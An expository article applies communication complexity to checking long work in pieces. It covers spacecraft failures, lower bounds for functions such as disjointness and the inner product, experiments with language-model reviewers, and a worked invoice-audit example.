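# Oversight tasks whose errors span distant parts, and which of them are provably hard to check in pieces

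## Checking work in pieces

Oversight means checking work before people rely on it, such as reading a program for faults or a long report for contradictions. When the work is too long for one reader, it is usually divided into pieces. Each reviewer, a person or an AI model, reads one piece and sends a message about it to whoever decides about the whole. Some errors are missed because they involve a cross-piece dependency, a fact about the whole that nobody can settle from any one piece. Communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, measures how much information the reviewers would have to exchange to settle such facts. For some checks, the amount is provably close to the length of the pieces themselves.

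A spacecraft's landing system can fail even if separate reviewers check every part and find no fault. One reviewer may find that the documentation of the landing legs is accurate, and another that the code that stops the descent engines at touchdown meets its requirements, and the spacecraft may still crash. Something close to this probably happened to NASA's Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* explains that the sensors in the lander's legs gave a brief false signal whenever the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about the signal, but the software requirements did not describe it, and the software designers did not account for it. The cause of the loss remains unknown, but on the most likely account the software registered the false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres up, and the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

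Leveson studied five spacecraft accidents and found that in most of them the components had met their specifications but their combined behaviour was disastrous. The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, one of the five, fits that description less well. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces it to a ground software file that gave thruster data in pound-seconds, while the people modelling the trajectory assumed newton-seconds. The numbers were off by a factor of 4.45, and the spacecraft reached Mars about 170 kilometres lower than planned. The interface documentation required metric units, so a reviewer with that document and the file could have caught the error without seeing the trajectory models. A written interface like this allows a dependency between two pieces to be checked by comparing each piece separately with the document. The lander's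 requirements lacked the sentence that would have made this possible.

### Why reviewers divide the work

People divide long reviews because they have limited time and can keep only a few things in mind at once. Language models can take in far more text, but they get worse at combining what they have read as the text grows. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). It separated recall, which requires finding an answer stated in the input, from state tracking, which requires applying a long series of changes to a starting state, such as following balls under cups as the cups are swapped. Leading models, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, scored near the maximum on the recall tests even at 512,000 tokens, but on three of the state-tracking tasks they often did no better than naive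 guessing strategies. In a comparison of selected models, scores on the benchmark's own tasks fell by up to 80 percent between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

Those figures probably overstate the weakness of a working reviewer, since Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the state-tracking tasks by writing code. Still, *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Several frontier models did well on inputs of 128,000 tokens, but their scores dropped sharply when the tasks became harder. Recall is enough to find a flaw that is visible in one place, but finding an error that arises from the combination of distant parts requires something more like state tracking.

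AI safety gives another reason to divide the work. Scalable oversight research looks for ways people could supervise AI systems whose output they cannot judge unaided. One proposal is factored cognition, which the textbook chapter *Task Decomposition*, following the research organisation Ought, defines as breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". The hope is that weak judges can supervise a strong system without any of them understanding the whole, because each answers a question small enough to get right and the answers combine into a verdict. Two better-known oversight proposals, debate and iterated distillation and amplification, also break tasks into smaller ones.

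According to the chapter, a good decomposition has sub-tasks that people can split further, complete independently and put back together. For example, a summarizer can work on one paragraph without needing to understand the book. Independence is the doubtful requirement. The engineer with the shutdown code had no reason, from the code alone, to wonder what the leg sensors do before landing. How many real tasks are independent enough is disputed, but *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) describes systems that increasingly split work among several language models with different contexts. In its tests on six benchmarks, including software repair and customer service, messages between models helped when the receiving model's own view lacked useful context.

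### Yao's model

The mathematics of such messages begins with Yao's *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing* (1979). Two people hold one number each, i and j, and neither can see the other's. Both know a function f, whose value is 0 or 1, and they want to find f(i, j). They send each other one bit at a time, and Yao asked how few bits they need to exchange.

Later authors call the two parties Alice and Bob and give each a string of n bits. In the model described in *Communication and information complexity* (Braverman, 2022), Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power, and only the bits they exchange are counted. The assumption of unlimited computing power is deliberately unrealistic, so that any remaining difficulty comes only from the separation of the inputs.

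Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a protocol, a rule that fixes who speaks next and determines each bit from the speaker's own input and the conversation so far. The protocol forms a tree that branches at every bit and has an answer at each leaf. The depth of the tree is the largest number of bits the protocol uses on any input. The communication complexity of a function is the smallest depth of any protocol that computes it correctly on every input.

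That cost never exceeds n + 1. As University of Waterloo's *Communication Complexity* notes, Alice can always send her whole input, after which Bob works out the answer and sends it back. An "expensive" function is therefore one for which nothing much better exists than handing over the entire piece. Many functions are far cheaper. Yao's own first example was whether i + j is odd or even, for which one bit is enough, because Alice only has to convey whether her number is odd. (The Waterloo notes count two bits for the parity of two strings, since in their protocol Bob sends a bit as well.)

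Proofs that computing a function requires a lot of communication rest on the following observation. Suppose Alice and Bob exchange exactly the same bits when Alice holds x and Bob holds y as when Alice holds x′ and Bob holds y′. Then they also exchange those bits when Alice holds x and Bob holds y′, because neither ever receives anything that would make them act differently. The protocol therefore gives the same answer in all three cases.

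In the orbiter example, one reviewer has the thruster file and the other has the trajectory program, and each piece may use pounds or newtons. The pieces are consistent if both use the same unit. Suppose the reviewers send the same message, "units consistent throughout", whether both pieces use pounds or both use newtons. They will then send that message when the file is in pounds and the program expects newtons, and they will approve the mismatch. If one reviewer instead sends a single bit identifying the unit, the other can detect the mismatch. In general, a protocol of k bits allows at most 2^k different conversations, so if checking correctly requires a great many different conversations, k has to be large.

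A lower bound on worst-case communication means that every protocol using fewer bits fails on at least one input, but it doesn't establish how often such inputs occur. In a randomized protocol, Alice and Bob may toss coins that both can see, and they need the right answer only with high probability, though still on every input. For some functions, this eliminates nearly all of the communication. Without coins, they need n + 1 bits to check whether two long n-bit strings are equal, but with coins they can compare short fingerprints of the strings, which takes on the order of log n bits according to Braverman.

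One can also fix a probability distribution over the inputs and let the protocol fail on a small share of them. Braverman shows that for every function there is some distribution on which this relaxed task requires as much communication as the randomized one. That distribution may look nothing like ordinary inputs. For example, deciding whether two sets have no element in common requires a lot of communication in general. But two sets drawn uniformly at random almost always overlap, so a protocol could answer "they overlap" without sending a bit and would nearly always be right. For oversight, the difficulty of checking work in pieces therefore depends a good deal on where the artifacts come from.

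### One-way messages, conversations and many parties

In a one-way protocol, Alice sends a single message and Bob must answer from it. In an interactive protocol they go back and forth, which can take far less communication. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) illustrates this with a repair manual, an example of the index problem. One agent holds a table of K yes-or-no service decisions, and another knows the single error code that matters. If the agent with the table has to speak first, its message must grow in proportion to K, since any entry might be the one needed. If the other agent first names the code, the exchange takes about log₂ K bits for the code and one for the reply, or seven bits for 64 entries.

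Chu and Shen ran the task on two Qwen models with tables of 16 and 64 entries and room for 64 tokens of messages. Asking first gave 100 correct answers out of 100, and sending the table unasked gave 74. When the holder of the table knew the code from the start, both methods scored 100. Asking first also had no advantage when the researchers encoded the table compactly, because all 64 entries then fitted into the message. A lower bound that grows with K doesn't matter in practice while K is smaller than what a message can hold. This is relevant to real reviews, where messages can hold a lot. A 500-word summary has roughly 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits at eight bits a character.

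Pitassi (2022), in *Communication Complexity and Applications*, introduces two models with more than two parties. In the number-in-hand model, each party sees only its own input, as in a divided review. In the number-on-forehead model, each party sees every input except its own, as if ten reviewers each read nine tenths of the artifact. Two-party bounds are still useful for a divided review with many reviewers. Suppose ten reviewers are split into two groups of five. If two parties, each holding one group's half of the artifact, would need to exchange a million bits, the ten reviewers must exchange at least a million bits between the groups.

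*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) analyses a setup closer to current practice, in which an input is split into equal chunks among several agents, and one agent acts as manager and gives the answer. The number of messages needed varies widely with the task. A lookup needs a fixed number, however many agents there are, provided that every agent knows the query. A question that chains several facts, such as who is the friend of somebody's boss, needs more messages for each added link.

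### From the model to oversight

The terms of the model translate into those of a review as follows.

| Yao's model | Oversight | The Mars lander |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs together | The artifact | The landing system |
| A party | A reviewer | An engineer |
| A party's private input | The piece that the reviewer reads | The leg documentation, or the shutdown code |
| The transcript | Summaries, flags and answers | "The sensors give a false signal when the legs unfold" |
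| The function | Is there an error? | Can a false signal stop the engines? |

On this reading, one sentence from the reader of the leg documentation to the reader of the shutdown code would have been enough to catch the lander's error. But the first reader had many true sentences to choose from, and only the second could know which of them mattered. This was an index problem, and it would have been solved if the second reader had asked the first, "Does anything except the ground set off these sensors?"

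The content of a message matters as well as its length. Chu and Shen describe two agents, one that knows which connector a customer ordered and one that knows which connector the customer received. If there are two equally likely types, each agent honestly puts the chance of a match at 50 percent, whatever it has seen, so neither learns anything from exchanging these estimates. In a fuller version of the task with 60 test cases, combining such estimates gave 44 correct answers, while forwarding the specifications gave 60. A review procedure that collects only each reviewer's confidence in a piece has the same defect.

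The theory translates inexactly to real reviewers in two places. One is that it assumes unlimited computing power, which real reviewers don't have. Lower bounds still hold, because what is impossible for unlimited parties is impossible for weaker ones. Protocols that need little communication carry over less reliably, because a real reviewer has to be able to carry them out. Chu and Shen gave a Qwen model a complete table of 1,024 entries in compact form, and with its normal allowance for reasoning it found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. With eight times the allowance, it found all 25. A smaller model, Gemma, often failed to follow the protocol. In 32 of 50 exchanges, it left out the question it was supposed to ask.

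The model also fits review loosely in how the work is divided. In *Communication Complexity*, Umans lists the model's assumptions, one of which is that each party gets a fixed part of the input. In a review, somebody usually chooses the parts. If one engineer had received both the leg documentation and the shutdown code, the lander's flaw would have been within a single piece. A check can be hard under one division and trivial under another, so a claim that a task is hard to check in pieces has to specify the pieces or hold for every division the reviewers could practically use. A good division isn't always possible, because whoever chooses it needs some idea of which parts belong together, and those parts have to fit within what one reviewer can read.

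Lower bounds are proved for mathematical functions, and a code base or a novel is not obviously one of these. Complexity theorists extend a bound to a new task with a reduction, which shows that any efficient way to do the new task would also give an efficient way to solve a problem known to be hard. The Waterloo notes apply a reduction to a machine that reads a single tape and checks whether the text on it is a palindrome. The machine works alone, with no Alice or Bob, but it has to compare the two ends of the text and can carry only a fixed amount of information each time it crosses the middle. The known lower bound on the communication needed to compare two strings therefore implies that the machine's running time must grow with the square of the text's length. A lone reviewer with a small notebook, moving back and forth through a long document, may be in a similar position. What must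 be true of a real review task for such a bound to apply to it?

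## Which checks survive being split

Lower bounds on communication apply to particular functions, and functions that look similar can require very different amounts of communication. Parity, for example, is among the checks that require the least, even though it looks impossible to check in pieces.

Suppose a program edits a photograph in 1,000 stages, and any stage may flip the picture left to right. The picture comes out mirrored if the number of flips is odd. If each stage has an independent 50% chance of flipping the picture, someone who has read 999 stages still can't predict the result, because it depends on the stage they haven't read. Yet ten reviewers can determine whether the picture is mirrored if each reads a different 100 stages and reports one bit, whether the number of flips in them is odd or even. Anyone can then combine the ten reports.

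When people call a review task "parity-like", they could mean that a reviewer with only one piece can do no better than guess. Parity has this property, and secret sharing, which divides a secret into shares that are useless individually, relies on it. Or they could mean that the reviewers can't do the check by exchanging only short messages. Parity doesn't have this property, but a close relative, the inner product, does.

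The photograph program becomes an inner product problem if one reviewer gets the code, which shows which stages contain a flip, and another gets the configuration file, which shows which stages are on. A stage now flips the picture only if it contains a flip and is on. The picture comes out mirrored if the number of such stages is odd, so checking for mirroring means computing the inner product, modulo 2, of two 1,000-bit strings. No protocol can do this with much less communication than sending one of the strings in full.

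The reviewers have to communicate so much only because of how the work is divided. If each reviewer had both the code and the configuration for half of the stages, each could count the active flips in that half and report one bit. Showing that every piece looks harmless by itself therefore proves that the reviewers have to communicate, but not how much.

### Seven functions and their costs

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold n yes-or-no details, and Alice may send Bob a single message. Two versions of Alice's piece are interchangeable if they lead to the same answer with every piece Bob could have. Alice only has to tell Bob which group of interchangeable versions hers belongs to, so the number of groups determines how long her message has to be. For parity there are only two groups, odd and even, so one bit is enough.

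A sum has n + 1 groups, one for each possible count. Suppose two reviewers each have the results of 1,000 tests and want to know how many of the 2,000 failed. One can send the other her count in ten bits. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, calls such a count "a drop in the bucket" compared with n.

In the equality problem, Alice and Bob check whether their copies of an n-bit settings file agree. No two versions of Alice's file are interchangeable, since Bob might hold a copy of either. Each of the 2^n possible versions is therefore its own group, and Alice has to send n bits. She can send far fewer by using short random fingerprints. Alice and Bob toss one shared coin for each position in the file, keep the bits at the positions that come up heads, and compare the parity of the bits they kept. If the files are the same, the parities always match.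 If the files differ at some position, the coin for that position decides whether the parities match, so Alice and Bob notice the difference half of the time. After 20 repetitions, the chance of missing it is about one in a million, and Alice has sent 20 bits however long the file is.

That protocol uses coins that both can see. If each tosses coins in private instead, *Smaller Cuts, Higher Lower Bounds* (2019) gives on the order of log n bits of communication as both sufficient and necessary. Either way, the guarantee holds only if they toss the coins after the files are final, because someone who knew the outcome in advance could write two different files that pass.

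Even if Alice and Bob can flip coins, the index problem still requires a message of length of order n when Alice holds the repair manual's table and has to speak first. Roughgarden, who credits this result to Kremer and colleagues (1999), proves it for a table of random entries and a randomly chosen code. If the table is large enough and Alice's message is at most about a tenth of its length, Bob gives the wrong answer at least one time in eight. So the index problem is hard even when the inputs aren't chosen to be difficult.

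Disjointness fits many rules of the form "nothing may be both". For example, a company might require that no account can both create and approve payments. If Alice has the list of accounts that can create payments and Bob has the list of those that can approve them, the rule holds when the two lists are disjoint. Coins help far less here than with equality. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger, and separately Razborov, proved in papers published in 1992 that even with coins, Alice and Bob must exchange on the order of n bits. Braverman, Ellen and colleagues (2014), in *Tight Bounds for Set Disjointness in the Message Passing Model*, call this one of the most widely applied lower bounds in communication complexity.

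The inputs that make disjointness hard resemble mostly sound work with one possible flaw. In the distribution that Braverman describes, each account is at random on Alice's list, on Bob's list or on neither. Then, with probability one half, one randomly chosen account is put on both lists, and the reviewers have to find out whether this happened. These lists are long, however, each containing about a third of all accounts. If only 20 accounts out of a million can create payments, Alice can name them all in 400 bits. *On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems* (2013) shows that, without coin flips, lists of at most k entries out of n require on the order of k log(2n/k) bits of communication. The amount of communication therefore depends mainly on the number of details that could be relevant, which may be far smaller than the size of the artifact.

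Known structure can also let reviewers check disjointness with little communication, provided that they can talk back and forth. Roughgarden gives an example about graphs that can be restated in terms of software packages. Both reviewers have a chart of which packages are compatible. Alice holds a set of packages that are all compatible with one another, and Bob holds a set in which no two are compatible, so they share at most one package. They want to know whether they share one. In the worst case, a single message from Alice has to be of order n bits, but the following conversation takes only about (log n)² bits.

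1. Alice names one of her packages that is compatible with fewer than half of the packages still in question, if she has one.
2. If Bob has it too, they are finished. If not, they discard every package that is incompatible with it, because Alice can't have any of those. At least about half of the packages drop out.
3. If Alice has no such package, Bob names one of his that is compatible with at least half. If Alice doesn't have it, they discard every package that is compatible with it, because Bob can't have any of those.
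4. They repeat this until they find a shared package or neither of them can name one, in which case the sets are disjoint.

For a million packages, the whole conversation takes at most about 20 rounds of some 40 bits each, which is fewer than 1,000 bits.

With many reviewers, the amount of communication needed also depends on how they exchange messages. Braverman and colleagues study k parties who each hold a set and report to a coordinator over private channels. The parties want to know whether any of n possible elements is in all k sets, such as whether any of n passwords opens all k systems. Braverman and colleagues prove that this takes order nk communication when k is at least of order log n, so the reviewers can do essentially no better than send in everything they have. To clear a password, the coordinator has to find a system that rejects it, and if only one does, that can mean asking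 a large share of the reviewers about it. If the reviewers instead write on a board that all of them can read, they need only about n log k communication.

Alice and Bob must exchange order n bits to compute the inner product, even if they use randomness, as Chor and Goldreich showed in 1988. Unlike with disjointness, a partial check doesn't help. Suppose Alice and Bob accept an error rate of 1/2 − ε, slightly better than guessing. For disjointness, *Are We Still Missing an Item?* (2024) gives a lower bound of order εn, and sampling comes close to it. If Alice sends her entries for a random 1 percent of the accounts, Bob has a 1 percent chance of catching a single violation. For the inner product, sampling the stages doesn't help because the stages outside the sample still leave the answer undecided, just as the last stage did with parity.

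In pointer chasing, each party holds a table of references into the other's table. Alice might have the clauses of a contract and Bob its schedules, where clause 3 refers to item 40 of a schedule, item 40 refers back to clause 17, and so on. If they take turns following the chain, each message is one reference, so six steps through tables of 1,000 entries take about 60 bits. If Alice can send only one message, she doesn't know which of her clauses Bob's item will lead back to, so she faces the index problem and has to send order n bits for tables of n entries. Nisan and Wigderson proved in 1993 that, for any fixed number of steps, allowing one round too few raises the number of bits needed from about log n to order n.

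The table lists the number of bits communicated, not counting the one bit Bob uses to report the answer. In every row but the last, Alice holds 1101. Bob holds 1011, except in the index problem, where he holds a position.

| Function | Answer in the example | Bits without coins | Bits with coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Six ones in total, so even | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 6 | about log n | order log n |
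| Equality | Not equal | n | order log n with private coins, a fixed number with shared ones |
| Index | Position 3 of Alice's string holds 0 | n if only Alice speaks, about log n if Bob asks first | order n if only Alice speaks |
| Disjointness | Not disjoint, since both hold a one at positions 1 and 4 | n | order n |
| Inner product | Two shared ones, so even | order n | order n |
| Pointer chasing, k steps | Alice's entry 1 leads to 3, Bob's entry 3 to 4, Alice's entry 4 to 2 | about k log n with enough rounds, order n with one too few | the same for a fixed k |

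### Two proofs

The proof for equality uses the mixing observation from Yao's model. There are 2^n cases in which Alice and Bob hold the same n-bit string. If two of these cases, with strings x and x′, produced the same conversation, Alice and Bob would also have that conversation when she holds x and he holds x′, and they would wrongly conclude that the strings are equal. So the equal cases need 2^n different conversations, and the unequal cases need at least one more. Since n bits allow only 2^n conversations, n bits are not enough. For n = 3, where the University of Waterloo notes show the full grid, Alice and Bob need at least nine conversations, but three bits allow only eight.

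Complexity theorists call a collection of inputs a fooling set when no two of them can share a conversation. Disjointness also has one. *Infinite Communication Complexity and KW Games* (2026) uses the pairs in which Bob's set contains exactly the elements that Alice's lacks. Take two pairs with different sets x and x′ for Alice. Some element is in one of these sets but not the other, say in x but not x′. The set Bob holds in the pair with x′ then contains that element, so if Alice holds x and Bob holds that set, their sets overlap. Therefore no two pairs can share a conversation, and there are 2^n pairs.

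One can also show that no single conversation covers many inputs, rather than finding inputs that need separate conversations. *Non-Deterministic Communication Complexity of Regular Languages* (2008) does this for disjointness. In a grid with a row for each string Alice could hold and a column for each string Bob could hold, the inputs that lead to one conversation always form a rectangle, meaning every combination of some set of rows with some set of columns. There are 3^n disjoint pairs, since each element is with Alice, with Bob or with neither. But a rectangle that contains only disjoint pairs has at most 2^n cells, because every element that appears in any of its rows must be missing from all of its columns. Covering the disjoint pairs therefore takes at least (3/2)^n rectangles, so checking disjointness takes at least 0.58n bits of communication.

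When Alice and Bob use coins, they may make mistakes, so a rectangle may contain some cells where their answer is wrong. The proof for the inner product therefore shows that every large rectangle has nearly equal numbers of odd and even cells. Each cell gets +1 if the inner product is even and −1 if it is odd. The columns for two different strings y and y′ agree in exactly half of their rows, because they agree in row x when x has an even number of ones at the positions where y and y′ differ, and half of all strings x do. Multiplying the two columns cell by cell and adding up the products therefore gives zero.

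Now take a rectangle with a rows and b columns, and add its b columns together over all 2^n rows of the grid. If one squares the entries of the combined column and adds them up, the products of different columns cancel, which leaves b · 2^n. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the total of any a of these entries:

|number of even cells − number of odd cells| ≤ √(a · b · 2^n) ≤ 2^(3n/2)

The grid has 2^(2n) cells, so the imbalance in any rectangle is at most 2^(−n/2) of the grid. A protocol of k bits divides the grid into at most 2^k rectangles, and Alice and Bob give the same answer throughout each one. On random inputs, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones is therefore at most 2^k · 2^(−n/2). With 1,000 details, they need at least 495 bits to be right 51 percent of the time. Braverman gives the general form of this argument, the discrepancy bound, which works for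 any function whose large rectangles are all nearly balanced.

The inner product is hard in a much stronger sense than equality, because it is hard even on random inputs, where a protocol that sends too little does barely better than a coin toss. The fooling set for equality consists of inputs on which the strings agree. Two random strings almost never agree, so Alice and Bob could answer "not equal" without exchanging anything.

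### Certificates

Some answers are hard to find but easy to confirm with a short pointer, called a certificate. For example, if an account is on both payment lists, anyone who knows this can prove it by giving the account number, which Alice and Bob each look up in their own list. For a million accounts, the number takes 20 bits.

A short certificate cannot prove that a result is clean. Suppose a certificate convinces Alice and Bob that all is well when she holds x and he holds x's partner from the fooling set. If the same certificate also works for x′ and its partner, it will convince them when Alice holds x and Bob holds the partner of x′, or the reverse, because each checks it only against their own piece. But one of these two mixed pairs overlaps, so they would wrongly accept it. Every pair in the fooling set therefore needs its own certificate, which takes n bits. Roughgarden notes that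 lower bounds of this kind also apply to randomized protocols that err in only one direction.

In the equality problem, a short certificate can prove that the files differ, because one position and its value are enough, but no short certificate can prove that they match. In pointer chasing, a list of the references along the path proves the answer, whatever it is. The list takes about k log n bits, even when a single message from Alice would have to be long.

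The inner product has no short certificate for either answer. A certificate that proves "odd" can be valid only on a rectangle of only odd cells. By the bound above, such a rectangle has at most 2^(3n/2) cells, and about half of the 2^(2n) cells are odd, so covering them takes about 2^(n/2 − 1) certificates, or roughly n/2 bits each. The same is true for "even". For the photograph program with 1,000 stages, someone who knows that the picture comes out mirrored would need about 500 bits to prove it to the two reviewers. In practice, people would run the program on a photograph, which abandons the split by bringing the code and the configuration together.

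What a reviewer can easily prove depends on whether the flaw is an overlap or the lack of one. With the payment lists, the flaw is an overlap, so it is easy to prove that a flaw exists but not that there is none. When two rescue teams need at least one radio channel in common, the flaw is the lack of an overlap. A team leader can prove there is no flaw by naming a shared channel, but a warning that the teams share none has no short proof.

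Neither Alice nor Bob can find the shared account number from one list alone, so whoever supplies it as a certificate must have seen both lists or guessed correctly. That person needn't be trustworthy, because the reviewers will catch a false certificate when they look it up. Exchanges with an untrusted prover or between two debaters can further reduce the work that some checks require.

### Language models as the reviewers

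So far, Alice and Bob could work out anything from their own pieces, however much computation it took. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replace them with transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, which need many reasoning steps for some tasks. For an input of length N divided among w agents, the researchers count the tokens the agents send one another and measure the depth of the computation, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence, and so roughly the waiting time. They find three regimes.

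The first is recall, such as finding the value that goes with a given key. It needs only a fixed number of messages, and its depth stays constant however long the input is, so splitting the input gives the system more room without any penalty.

State tracking, the second regime, includes parity and the balls under cups. Communication grows in proportion to w, because every chunk can change the answer, so every agent has to report. But the depth falls from order N to about N/w + log w, because the agents work through their chunks at the same time and then repeatedly combine their results in pairs until one remains. Any series of swaps of five balls amounts to one of 120 rearrangements, so an agent can summarize thousands of swaps in seven bits.

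This works because the thing being tracked has only a few possible states. A program with 20 independent on-off settings has about a million possible states, and a reviewer who doesn't know the settings at the start of a piece might have to describe what the piece does to each one. Reviewers who work in order can avoid that by passing on the current settings in 20 bits, but then each reviewer has to wait for the previous one to finish.

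The third regime is k-hop reasoning, the chained questions about friends and bosses, which is close to pointer chasing. Communication is proportional to the number of links, k. In the worst case depth is too, up to a logarithmic factor, so adding agents doesn't shorten the wait. The paper also rules out a fourth regime, in which extra agents make a system much faster while the total number of messages stays constant, because a single agent could do any such task in a constant number of steps.

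Their lower bound for k-hop reasoning also depends on how the input is divided. It rests on an earlier result by Tesson and Thérien about a series of k rearrangements of five objects. If one agent holds the odd-numbered rearrangements and the other holds the even-numbered ones, they have to exchange on the order of k bits. But seven bits are enough if each agent holds one half of the series, split at the midpoint, since the task is then ordinary state tracking.

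Voting is a poor replacement for dividing the work in this way. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compare two systems that compute parity, both with depth of order log N. In one, N agents combine their results as a tree. In the other, every agent reads the whole input, reasons for order log N steps and votes. The number of voters needed to get every input right grows almost exponentially with a power of N. The proof covers only voting that is always right, but they conjecture that something similar holds when voters only need good accuracy.

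They also tested the protocols on two 2024 Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. They fixed in advance who would send what to whom, so the models only had to carry out their own steps. They left out reasoning models, partly because these tend not to follow a prescribed strategy. Newer models would probably do better with every method, so the tests are more useful for comparing the protocols than for judging what models can do.

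On recall, voting and splitting did about equally well on lists of 64 to 512 pairs, and splitting did better on longer lists. On chains of 4 to 20 relations, asking the agents about one relation at a time generally beat voting, and by more as the chains got longer. With only four relations, voting sometimes won. The researchers suggest that on short chains the risk of an error in one of the rounds outweighs the benefit of searching a smaller set of facts.

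For parity, the inputs were random strings of 16 to 512 bits. In one protocol, each worker took eight bits and a single manager combined all the reports. In the other, the agents combined results four at a time in a tree. The tree was the most accurate method, especially on longer strings. With 512 bits, the single manager combined 64 reports, which is itself a long parity problem, while no agent in the tree handled more than four bits. The smaller model did worse because it more often strayed from the instructions or misread bits.

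Cheap messages don't make parity a safe check, because it has no tolerance for mistakes. The final answer is wrong whenever an odd number of agents make an error. If each of M agents errs with probability ε, independently of the others, the probability of a wrong answer is

(1 − (1 − 2ε)^M) / 2

A tree that combines 256 bits four at a time uses 85 agents. If each agent is wrong 1 percent of the time, the final answer is wrong 41 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. If each is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, the final answer is wrong 8 percent of the time. Having three agents do each step and take the majority answer would reduce a 1 percent error rate per step to about 0.03 percent, and the final answer would be wrong about 2.5 percent of the time. This assumes the three agents err independently, but copies of the same model may well make the same mistake.

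## How to judge whether a task can be checked in pieces

Lower bounds are theorems about strings of bits, but a reviewer starts with documents and a suspicion that something in them is wrong. The following steps show how to apply the theorems to such a review.

1. State the error as a yes-or-no property of the whole artifact.
2. Fix the pieces that the reviewers will read.
3. Count the details in each piece that can vary independently.
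4. Look for a protocol with short messages.
5. If none turns up, attempt a reduction from disjointness or the inner product.
6. Ask whether the error has a certificate.
7. Ask whether the hard inputs occur in practice.

Suppose a company has ten departments, and ten accountants each check one department's 100 invoices and report to an auditor. Each invoice can be for up to $100,000. The auditor suspects that someone is evading the spending rules.

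### Turning a suspicion into a function

No protocol can compute "somebody is getting round the rules", so the auditor has to say what would be true of the 1,000 invoices if the suspicion were right. An invoice might exceed the $50,000 cap on single purchases, or the invoices together might exceed the $40 million budget. Or one vendor might bill two departments, which the company forbids because the vendor could then split a large job into invoices under the cap.

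These questions need very different amounts of communication. If an auditor combines them into "Are the invoices in order?", the whole review needs as much communication as its most demanding question. An auditor can also easily ask for more precision than the decision needs. A department's total is at most $10 million, or a billion cents, so an accountant needs 30 bits to report it exactly, but only seven to report it to the nearest $100,000. With that rounding, the grand total is off by at most $500,000, which matters only if spending is close to the budget.

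If two careful people who had each read all 1,000 invoices would still disagree about whether the spending "looks suspicious", the property is too vague for this test. Disagreement among the ten accountants is then no evidence that dividing the invoices caused it.

The vendor check requires little communication if the auditor sorts the invoices by vendor instead of by department. Each vendor's invoices then all go to one accountant, who can report in one bit whether any vendor appears under two departments. But one accountant could check a department's budget alone under the old division, and under the new one every accountant has to report ten subtotals, or 300 bits. Sorting also requires someone to read the vendor's name on all 1,000 invoices, which is already most of the vendor check. It is a mistake to call a task hard because it is hard under a division nobody would choose.

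The usual mistake in counting the details that matter is to count the length of the documents, or everything that could in principle appear in them, when far fewer details can vary. Suppose accountants are checking their vendor lists for clashes, and the company has 10,000 registered vendors. An accountant with 100 invoices has at most 100 vendors to list. Each vendor's number takes 14 bits, so the list takes at most 1,400 bits, or about 800 with a code that ignores the order of the names. Sending a yes-or-no answer for every registered vendor would take 10,000 bits. If everybody knows that a department may use only 128 approved vendors, its accountant needs to send only 128 bits, one for each approved vendor.

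Even a correct count gives only an upper bound on the number of bits needed. The grand total depends on every amount on every invoice. At 24 bits an amount, that is 2,400 bits per accountant, but 30 bits from each are enough.

### Looking for a protocol, then for a proof

To find a protocol that needs little communication between reviewers, one can try the methods that work for the standard functions: counts and sums, random fingerprints, asking before answering, or passing a running state from one reviewer to the next. The table gives protocols for the auditor's questions and one additional question.

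| Question | What each accountant sends | Bits per accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Is any invoice above the cap? | Yes or no | 1 |
| Is the grand total above the budget? | The department's total in cents | 30 |
| What is the median invoice? | How many invoices are at or below an amount the auditor names, 24 times | 168 |
| Does any vendor bill two departments? | A list of vendor numbers | 1,400 |

The auditor can find the median without collecting all the amounts, even though no accountant's own median determines it. The auditor names an amount, adds up the ten counts, and sees whether the median is higher or lower. Each round halves the range, so 24 rounds are enough to narrow $100,000 down to a cent. Someone who considered only single messages might conclude that finding the median takes 2,400 bits.

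The most serious mistake in this procedure is to treat a failure to find a protocol that needs little communication as proof that none exists. The search may have missed one that uses a conversation or a random fingerprint. Only a lower bound rules them all out, because it covers every protocol, including those nobody has thought of. The opposite mistake is to accept a protocol because it worked on a few examples. If each accountant names only their department's ten largest vendors, the auditor will catch the clashes that involve large vendors and miss the rest.

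When the search fails, the next step is to try a reduction, which for the vendor check starts from a problem called disjointness. Alice and Bob each hold a set drawn from the same 100 elements, and they want to know whether the sets overlap. Each element stands for a vendor. Alice writes an invoice from every vendor in her set and addresses it to the marketing department. Bob does the same for engineering. Each then pads the pile to 100 invoices with vendors that nobody else uses. Some vendor now bills both departments exactly when the two sets overlap, so any protocol that finds vendor clashes also solves disjointness with the same number of bits. Disjointness on 100 elements requires on the order of 100 bits, even with randomness, so the vendor check does too.

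The reduction doesn't prove that the check needs 10,000 bits, because 100 invoices can't list 5,000 vendors. Without randomness, the known lower bound for sets of at most 100 vendors out of 10,000 is on the order of 760 bits, so the accountants' lists are not far from the best they can do.

Alice and Bob must be able to build their own piles without seeing each other's sets, since otherwise building the piles would itself take communication. The piles must also be ones that an accountant could actually receive. The most common error is to run the reduction backwards, and people who say that a task "looks like disjointness" have often done this. For example, the cap check can be rewritten as a disjointness problem in which one set holds the amounts in the pile, the other holds all amounts above $50,000, and the invoices pass if the sets are disjoint. This proves only that a protocol for disjointness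 would also check the cap. The cap check still takes one bit of communication, because everybody knows the second set in advance.

A small change to the question can make it as hard as computing the inner product. If the auditor asks exactly how many vendors two departments share, anyone who learns the number also learns whether it is odd, which is the inner product of the two lists modulo 2. Counting the overlap exactly is therefore hard even when the lists are random. A rough estimate is much easier, since the accountants can compare a sample.

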